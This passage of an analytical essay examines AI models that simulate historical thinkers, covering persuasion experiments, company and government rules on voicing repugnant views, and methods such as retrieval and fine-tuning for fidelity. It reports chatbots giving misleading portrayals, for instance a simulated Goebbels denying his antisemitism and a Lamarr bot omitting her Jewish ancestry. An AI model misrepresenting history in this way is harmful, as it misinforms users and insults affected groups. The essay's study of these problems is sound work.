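| People 100 years ago, rated by GPT-5.5 users | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The main outcome was the gap between ratings of people today and people a century ago. Among Talkie users, this gap went from −0.80, meaning that people today seemed worse, to 0.07. Among GPT-5.5 users, it went from −0.61 to −0.54. The average change was 0.79 points larger with Talkie (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Dividing this difference by the typical spread of individual changes gives the effect size, d = 0.56, which psychologists usually call medium. The effect was smaller (d = 0.39) on a second question, about how well people lived up to their own values.

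Talkie users were also more likely to say the conversation had changed how they viewed the past and present (d = 0.59), but not significantly more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own perspectives and values (d = 0.12). One wrote that it had made them think about "how hard it was to be a woman". The result on values is mildly reassuring about persuasion, but the question didn't cover the direction in which anyone's values had changed, and the experiment didn't test whether participants had become more sympathetic to the views Talkie expressed.

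The result also gives mixed support to the argument from understanding, whose supporters hope that users will learn how decent people defended wrongs. Participants lowered their estimate of how much people in 1930 valued kindness and honesty, so they may instead have concluded that those people were not very decent. Many of their questions to Talkie were about women, race and homosexuality, but someone of that period could have held harsh views on all three and still valued honesty as much as people do now. The average participant did end up closer to survey evidence that morality has stayed roughly stable, but those surveys all began after 1930.

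The comparison has other limits. The two models differed in size, style and ability as well as in the age of their training text. Talkie users knew they were talking to a historical model, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Their ratings of people 20 years ago also fell, although Talkie contains nothing about that period. The researchers suggest that participants who lowered their rating for 1930 then adjusted their ratings for the years in between. Participants gave their final ratings minutes after a single session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

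The experiment's most important gap for choosing between forms of voicing is that no group read an article or a set of quotations expressing the same views. The experiment shows that encountering old opinions can change how people see the past, but not that the opinions have to come from a character. To represent one person instead of an era, *Time Machine Experiments* proposes training a model further on that person's writings up to a chosen date and testing it against their later work. Such a model would allow a closer test.

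### Four forms of the same argument

A user who wants to know why Aristotle defended slavery could receive any of these answers. All but the quoted words are invented:

- **First-person speech:** "Some people can follow reasoning but have none of their own. It is better for them to have a master, as it is better for the body to obey the soul."
- **Third-person report:** "Aristotle believed that some people could follow reasoning but had none of their own, and concluded that slavery was good for them."
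- **Quotation with its source:** In the first book of the *Politics*, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, Aristotle writes that "the lower sort are by nature slaves".
- **Framed speech:** A note outside the character's words gives the date and text and explains that a model is speaking. The first-person speech follows. A second note adds that some of Aristotle's contemporaries thought slavery unjust, and that no human population lacks reason.

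The table gives a judgment, not a measurement, of how well each form meets the objections.

| Objection | First-person speech | Third-person report | Quotation with source | Framed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to living groups | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Persuasion | No | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Propaganda use | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| False authority | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
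| Children as users | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

The third-person report does best because the model can attribute the view to Aristotle in every sentence. The model can still soften his view by leaving out the offensive part, just as easily as when it speaks in his voice. Readers also can't argue with him directly, although they can still ask how he would have answered an objection.

A quotation is the easiest form to check, if the model hasn't invented it. But a user can't question it, and a short one may work as a slogan. "The lower sort are by nature slaves" is more useful to a propagandist than a paragraph explaining Aristotle's reasoning. A careful selection would include his concession that some people are slaves only because they lost a war.

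Framed speech keeps the conversation that draws users to a simulated thinker while making clear that it is a simulation, and its notes don't alter Aristotle's words. The frame can fail if someone crops it out of a screenshot, or if it appears only at the start of a long conversation and the user forgets it. It also doesn't make the speech accurate, so a repentant Aristotle would still be a false portrayal even with a frame.

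When the user hasn't asked for a performance, a general assistant's best answer is probably a third-person report supported by quotations. Framed speech suits users who want to question Aristotle, particularly in a class with a teacher present. If a developer doesn't want the model to voice a view, the model should decline the part and report the view instead. Portraying Aristotle as repentant is worse than any of these options, because it spares the user some of the insult only by misinforming them about what he believed.

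### How OpenAI's rules apply to Aristotle and Luther

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It directs a model to state clearly that slavery is wrong if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, but to comply with requests for roleplay without trying to impose an objective point of view. Together, these rules allow an assistant that condemns slavery to play an Aristotle who defends it.

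OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and its permission for roleplay ranks below its ban on hateful content, which neither users nor app developers can override. The ban covers language that demeans or dehumanises people because of their race, religion, gender or similar traits. It allows depictions of such language for critical or educational purposes, from an objective point of view, if they don't endorse or legitimise it.

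Luther's call to burn synagogues would therefore be hard to voice in the first person, though a model could describe it. Aristotle's case is less clear. His defence of natural slavery, in its general form, doesn't single out a race or religion, but his claim that women are inferior to men does concern a protected group. None of the examples attached to the ban involves a historical character, so it is uncertain whether a character's endorsement counts as the model's.

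In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. An answer that gives the same quotation and says only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s breaks the rules, so a date and a source are not always enough framing. A disclaimer isn't always enough either, as the rules forbid a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS even if the model says that it disagrees.

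The rules also discourage unnecessary refusals. If a user asks a model to argue that Stalin was a good leader, it should make the case, and the approved answer mentions the millions of deaths his government caused. Users may also paste in a text and ask for a translation or summary, even if the model wouldn't be allowed to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that this gives someone who already has the text little extra power to do harm. A student could therefore paste in a chapter by Luther and get a faithful summary, but the model may not add new hateful material.

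OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow these rules, so the rules aren't evidence of what a simulated Aristotle will do. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles to them in December 2025 under which models should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. With these users, Aristotle explaining natural slavery would probably be acceptable, but Himmler describing a massacre might not be.

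OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, but also warns against condescending to them. Developers still have to decide which of these concerns matters more in a history lesson. A further revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises, which could help when someone wrongly assumes that Aristotle opposed slavery and asks why.

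### Rules from Anthropic, Washington and UNESCO

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, the claims Claude makes in its own name, so playing Aristotle at a user's request isn't lying. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. This counts against softening Aristotle's views, because he wouldn't recognise a case based on the equal dignity of all people.

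Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from part to part. The comparison supports voicing repugnant views faithfully, since a decent actor can play Iago as wicked. But training a model to keep constant values could accidentally teach it to make Iago less wicked. Anthropic also relies heavily on Claude's judgment about possible harm, so whether Claude should voice Luther's repugnant views may depend on whether the request comes from a seminar or from someone who wants a sermon to post.

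President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful when users seek facts or analysis and to prioritise historical accuracy. It also forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into these models, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

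An agency would have trouble defending a museum exhibit in which Jefferson Davis says he doesn't support slavery. A faithful portrayal should be compatible with the neutrality principle, because the visitor has asked for Davis's opinion. But it is unclear whether a request for roleplay counts as seeking facts. The order also doesn't define historical accuracy for questions on which scholars disagree, such as whether Kant gave up his ranking of races. Most apps that simulate historical figures aren't covered by a federal contract, so the order doesn't apply to them.

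UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published *AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting History?* with the World Jewish Congress in 2024. The report warns that AI systems can invent events and testimony and help people spread antisemitism. It cites the Historical Figures app, in which a simulated Joseph Goebbels claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. UNESCO urges governments and companies to follow its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but it can't compel them.

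These warnings count against a softened Goebbels, but they don't imply that companies should offer a faithful one, which would have to repeat Nazi propaganda. A third-person account that quotes Goebbels's diaries alongside survivors' testimony would avoid both problems.

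## What brings a simulated thinker closer to the record

To make a simulated thinker more faithful, a developer can add text to the prompt, have the model check its work, or change the model itself. Nobody appears to have compared these remedies on the same thinker, and the best evidence for several of them comes from anonymous writers or survey respondents.

### A date and a setting in the prompt

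The easiest remedy is to tell the model when and where the person is speaking, such as Kant in Königsberg in 1797. Readers then also know which documents to check the answer against. The test with shuffled descriptions in *Chronologic* showed that recent models use such details, but a model can't infer from a date and a profession where Kant disagreed with other professors in 1797.

A much longer prompt can also fail, as it did for a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who co-invented a radio technology. A doctoral researcher built it in 2024 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran it for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. Visitors' conversations with the chatbot were set in a Hollywood café in 1951. The prompt contained 64 instructions covering her life, inventions and manner of speaking, including instructions to avoid modern language and to know nothing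 later than 1951. The researcher had used interviews, documentaries and patents, but gave the model only the instructions.

The chatbot followed some instructions and ignored others. The prompt dated the film *Ecstasy* to 1933, but the chatbot placed it among Lamarr's successes of the 1940s. It kept producing stock chatbot phrases even after the builder banned words such as "delve" and "tapestry". It also repeated a remark about brains being more interesting than looks, which seems to come from an interview she gave in 1990.

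The chatbot's omissions were more serious. Lamarr's first husband was an arms manufacturer with ties to Mussolini and Hitler, and the chatbot had been instructed to mention that her parents opposed the marriage for this reason. But when a user said they didn't know her work, it mentioned only "a difficult marriage". Lamarr was born to Jewish parents, but when asked about her heritage, the chatbot called it "one of culture and resilience". It brought up Nazism, antisemitism or her Jewish ancestry only when the user asked very precise questions.

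The builder blames the commercial model's training for this blandness. The instruction to keep replies short may also have contributed, and a stronger model would probably have got the film's date right. Visitors liked the chatbot anyway, especially those new to the technology, so their approval isn't evidence that it was accurate.

When asked about people who simulate Lamarr's voice without consent, the chatbot called it "a violation of personal rights and integrity". The real Lamarr later sued companies that used her name or picture without permission, so she may have held this view. But the date matters, because a woman in 1951 would first have asked what simulating a voice meant.

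### The thinker's own texts, supplied with the question

The builder could have given the model Lamarr's own words through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt.

The Theodore Roosevelt exhibit in North Dakota works this way. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026), in *The Living Library*, describe how it handles subjects that Roosevelt, who died in 1919, never encountered. Suppose a visitor asks about social media:

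1. A model picks a theme from Roosevelt's own time, here reaching the people directly.
2. It chooses one of 108 stories that curators have prepared, and writes a search query for the archive.
3. The program retrieves letters and book excerpts that match the query.
4. A model writes Roosevelt's answer from the story and the excerpts.

In the example, Roosevelt replies, "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit", and speaks warmly of bypassing party bosses to address citizens directly.

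Such an answer can be a projection even when every passage behind it is authentic, because a model chose the comparison. In 1906 Roosevelt attacked journalists who raked up nothing but filth, and in 1908 he asked for the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer to be prosecuted for libel. A search for those episodes would have produced a Roosevelt who distrusts social media. A more careful exhibit would retrieve this comparison as well as the one the model chose, and have him explain why one fits better.

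Besides Roosevelt's own words, the archive also contains biographies and approved interpretive material that the avatar can draw on. The evidence in the social media example includes *The Bully Pulpit*, apparently Doris Kearns Goodwin's 2013 book. Even a text published under the person's own name may be unreliable. Lamarr, for example, disowned her ghostwritten autobiography.

Nearly 5,000 visitors used the exhibit in its first two weeks, in July 2026. Wang and colleagues measured its response time, which averaged 2.8 seconds. They didn't measure its faithfulness, and they say that this and its rate of anachronism remain open questions. They also didn't compare it with a simulated Roosevelt that lacked the archive.

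### Four Lincolns

Jacob Thomas, who proposed the Miranda hypothesis, has designed an experiment that would make that comparison for Abraham Lincoln. It tests whether documents can keep a model from blending different periods of his life:

| Moment | Lincoln's position |
|---|---|
| 1847 | A congressman who challenges President Polk's war with Mexico |
| 1858 | A Senate candidate who opposes slavery but rejects Black citizenship |
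| 1860 | A defender of the Union who promises to leave existing slavery alone and considers colonisation, the resettlement of Black Americans abroad |
| 1862–65 | A wartime president who frees slaves by proclamation and comes to see the war in religious terms |

The model plays Lincoln at four moments, under three conditions each. It receives his own writings from that moment, a modern biography, or only the date. It answers the same five questions in all 12 combinations, giving 60 responses. The questions cover a president's power to make war, the meaning of free labour, when a higher duty outweighs the law, what should become of freed people, and what equality means.

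The historian Rick Halpern wrote the questions and the scoring rules. An expert who doesn't know which condition produced an answer scores it like this:

score = 0.40·A + 0.35·D + 0.25·C

A is freedom from anachronism, D is consistency with the documents, and C is contextual plausibility, or whether the answer fits what Lincoln knew and cared about at the time. Halpern did not score answers on whether they sound like Lincoln, because a model can imitate his prose while reasoning from later ideas.

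Thomas predicts that giving a model only the date will produce the most anachronism and giving it Lincoln's own writings the least. He expects the errors from a biography to be the hardest to notice. A biographer knows how the life ended and can arrange earlier events to lead there. In 1858 Lincoln kept some of his language ambiguous to hold a coalition together, and a biographer may resolve the ambiguity by explaining what he was really doing. A model's Lincoln of 1858 might then confess that he is denying Black citizenship for now, to win votes, while preparing the country for equality. The names and dates would be right, and the answer would make more sense to a modern reader than the speech does, but it would present a biographer's interpretation as Lincoln's own testimony.

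The prediction could be wrong, because good biographies quote letters and point out contradictions, and for some moments there are few documents. Lincoln entered Congress only in December 1847 and set out his view of war powers in a letter from February 1848. A strict 1847 collection would exclude that letter, so a biography might give the model a better idea of his view.

The design has a few other weaknesses:

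- A weighted sum lets one quality make up for another. An answer with no marks for A and full marks for D and C still scores 60 out of 100. If anachronism is the main failure, the rules need a minimum mark for it.
- The scoring rules define D as following the supplied sources, but a biography is a supplied source, and the date-only condition has none. The expert should compare all 60 answers with the same period documents.
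- Lincoln's own writings would then be both the model's reading and the expert's answer key. Holding back some letters for scoring would show whether the model can extend his reasoning or only repeat it.
- Each cell contains one answer per question, so chance could explain a difference between two cells.

An earlier version of the plan, in *The Halpern Memo* (Thomas, 2026), proposed using Jon Meacham's 2022 biography of Lincoln. Its sample list of Lincoln's own writings ran from the debates of 1858 to the Second Inaugural of 1865, which could have produced a blend of Lincoln at different moments. Giving each moment its own texts is an improvement. The earlier plan also had AI agents challenge Lincoln's answers with prepared objections. This step would be worth keeping, because the simulated Darwin abandoned most of his period beliefs when a user questioned them.

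Thomas reported no results from the experiment in his 2026 talk, and none seem to have appeared since. The only answer he has shown is one in which Lincoln defends a president's power to act without Congress. He presents it as coming from the 1847 Lincoln, with the model given only a date, but he mentioned no date when he first showed it. If the model was never given a date, nothing limited it to the years before the Civil War.

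### Reports with citations, and a second look at the draft

A third-person report can cite a passage for each claim. The Roosevelt library already has something close to this in Campfire, a text chat that answers researchers' questions from the same archive without an avatar. Asking Campfire and the avatar the same questions would help show how much the role-play reduces accuracy, but nobody has published such a comparison.

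Citations help only if someone checks them. A model can cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim, leave out a passage that contradicts it, or get the date wrong. A ten-year dating error could reverse the answer to a question about Kant's views on race. *AI Historian* (2026) tested how well models assign sentences from historical narratives to a period. Simply prompting a model took under two and a half minutes, but the model often put sentences in the wrong period.

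The model can also criticise its own draft before the user sees it. In *Chronologic*, reasoning models usually recognised their own weak answers, but they were given the authentic passage for comparison. Without that passage, a critic with the same default values as the writer may find nothing wrong with a Kant who talks about human dignity and mercy. It may even suggest changes for balance that soften him further.

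The critic should work better with narrow instructions than when asked whether a draft is accurate. It could match each sentence to a supplied passage, mark the sentences that have none, and list any moral premise that the thinker didn't state. A museum may not have time for this. The Roosevelt exhibit does have a second model review the avatar's lines, but it checks them for safety, and by default it only observes while the avatar speaks.

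### Changing the model

Fine-tuning on a thinker's writings changes the model's weights, so the prompt doesn't need to include passages. There is good evidence that fine-tuning improves period style, but Underwood and colleagues consider it inadequate for historical research at present. They suggest it may be enough when the aim is only to avoid a jarring style. Fine-tuning on everything Kant published also mixes work from different dates, such as the essay of 1788 and the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Limiting the training to one period avoids this but leaves the model much less text to learn from.

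Thomas argues that fine-tuning makes the problem worse by adding a little of the person's writing to everything the model has already learned about them. The result may be more convincing without being more accurate. He has not tested this, but he cites research in which general models did better than specialised medical ones. A medical model, though, doesn't have to defend beliefs that experts now reject, as a simulated historical figure might. His stronger argument is that a historian can reread a letter in the prompt and dispute the model's reading of it, whereas nobody can easily tell which training passage produced a fine-tuned answer. Supplying documents also takes no special equipment, so a local archivist could do it.

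A more radical remedy, used by Kang, is to replace the assistant instructed to play a role with a base model that continues a life story. The base model first answers an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" many times, which produces stories by many imagined people. A program estimates each narrator's age, education and other traits, and matches the stories to real survey respondents. It scores each match by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. The matched story then goes before the survey question, and the base model continues as the story's narrator.

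Kang reports that these answers came closer to the opinions in Pew surveys than answers from earlier ways of assigning a persona did. Longer and more consistent stories worked better. The simulated partisans also reproduced real partisans' exaggerated ideas of what the other side thinks of them. This is good evidence that the method can simulate a population, but no known study has tried it on a dead philosopher.

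Mill would be a natural subject because he wrote his own life story. A researcher could place his *Autobiography* before an unfinished interview and have a base model write the next answer. This would avoid the assistant's habits, but later writing about Mill in the training text could still influence the answer. The *Autobiography*, published in 1873 after his death, also looks back on his life, so it could make his earlier views seem tidier than they were.

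Base models ramble, so for conversations Kang has the base model write several candidate replies and an instructed model pick the best. This could bring the assistant's values back. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model gives Mill's documented view in 60% of its drafts and a softer one in the rest, and the instructed model picks a softer draft whenever there is one. With eight drafts, the chance that all state the documented view is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so the user would get the softer Mill about 98% of the time. An instructed model told to judge only coherence might do much less harm.

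### Asking what Mill would say about a modern law

A reader can combine the remedies that don't require training a model. Suppose the reader wants to know whether Mill would support a law banning children under 16 from social media. Many people know him as a defender of free speech and might expect him to object.

A reader can start by finding dated passages in a full-text edition of Mill's works. A model can suggest search terms, such as "children" and "coercion", but the reader should confirm that every quotation exists and note its date. Mill revised the *Principles of Political Economy* through seven editions, so the reader should also note the edition. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill says that his principle of liberty doesn't cover children, who "must be protected against their own actions". In the *Principles*, first published in 1848, he says that the law should stop children from working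 too many hours. But in *On Liberty* he also objects to limiting the number of beer-houses, on the grounds that this inconveniences everyone because some people drink too much.

Next, give the model these passages and the date 1859, and ask for a third-person answer that separates what Mill wrote from what the model infers. The result might look like this:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The principle of liberty doesn't protect children from interference | Attested, 1859 |
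| The law should protect children from overwork | Attested, 1848 |
| Limiting beer-houses to prevent drunkenness wrongs everyone else | Attested, 1859 |
| A 15-year-old counts as a child | Inferred: Mill leaves the age of adulthood to the law |
| Social media harms children as overwork does | Inferred, and it depends on modern evidence |
| Checking every user's age is like limiting beer-houses | Inferred |

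The user can then open a new conversation, supply the same passages, and ask for the strongest case that Mill would oppose the ban. A good answer would use Mill's passage on beer-houses, since a ban may force every adult to prove their age. It could add that, to get children educated, Mill proposed fining fathers whose children failed public examinations, so he might prefer to hold parents responsible. If the answer instead relies on young people having a right to express themselves online, it adds a premise that Mill's exclusion of children doesn't support.

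Asking the model for its own opinion in a third conversation also helps. If the model gives the same verdict for the same reasons, the passages may have contributed little.

Finally, write down the conclusion with its uncertainty, for example:

> Mill's principle of liberty does not rule out the ban, because in 1859 he excluded children from the principle. It is uncertain whether he would have supported the ban. That depends on how much harm social media does, which we can't determine from his writings, and on whether he would have accepted age checks for adults.

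The reader should also note what evidence would change the answer. For example, a letter in which Mill discussed keeping cheap newspapers away from children would be stronger evidence than the comparisons with overwork and beer-houses.
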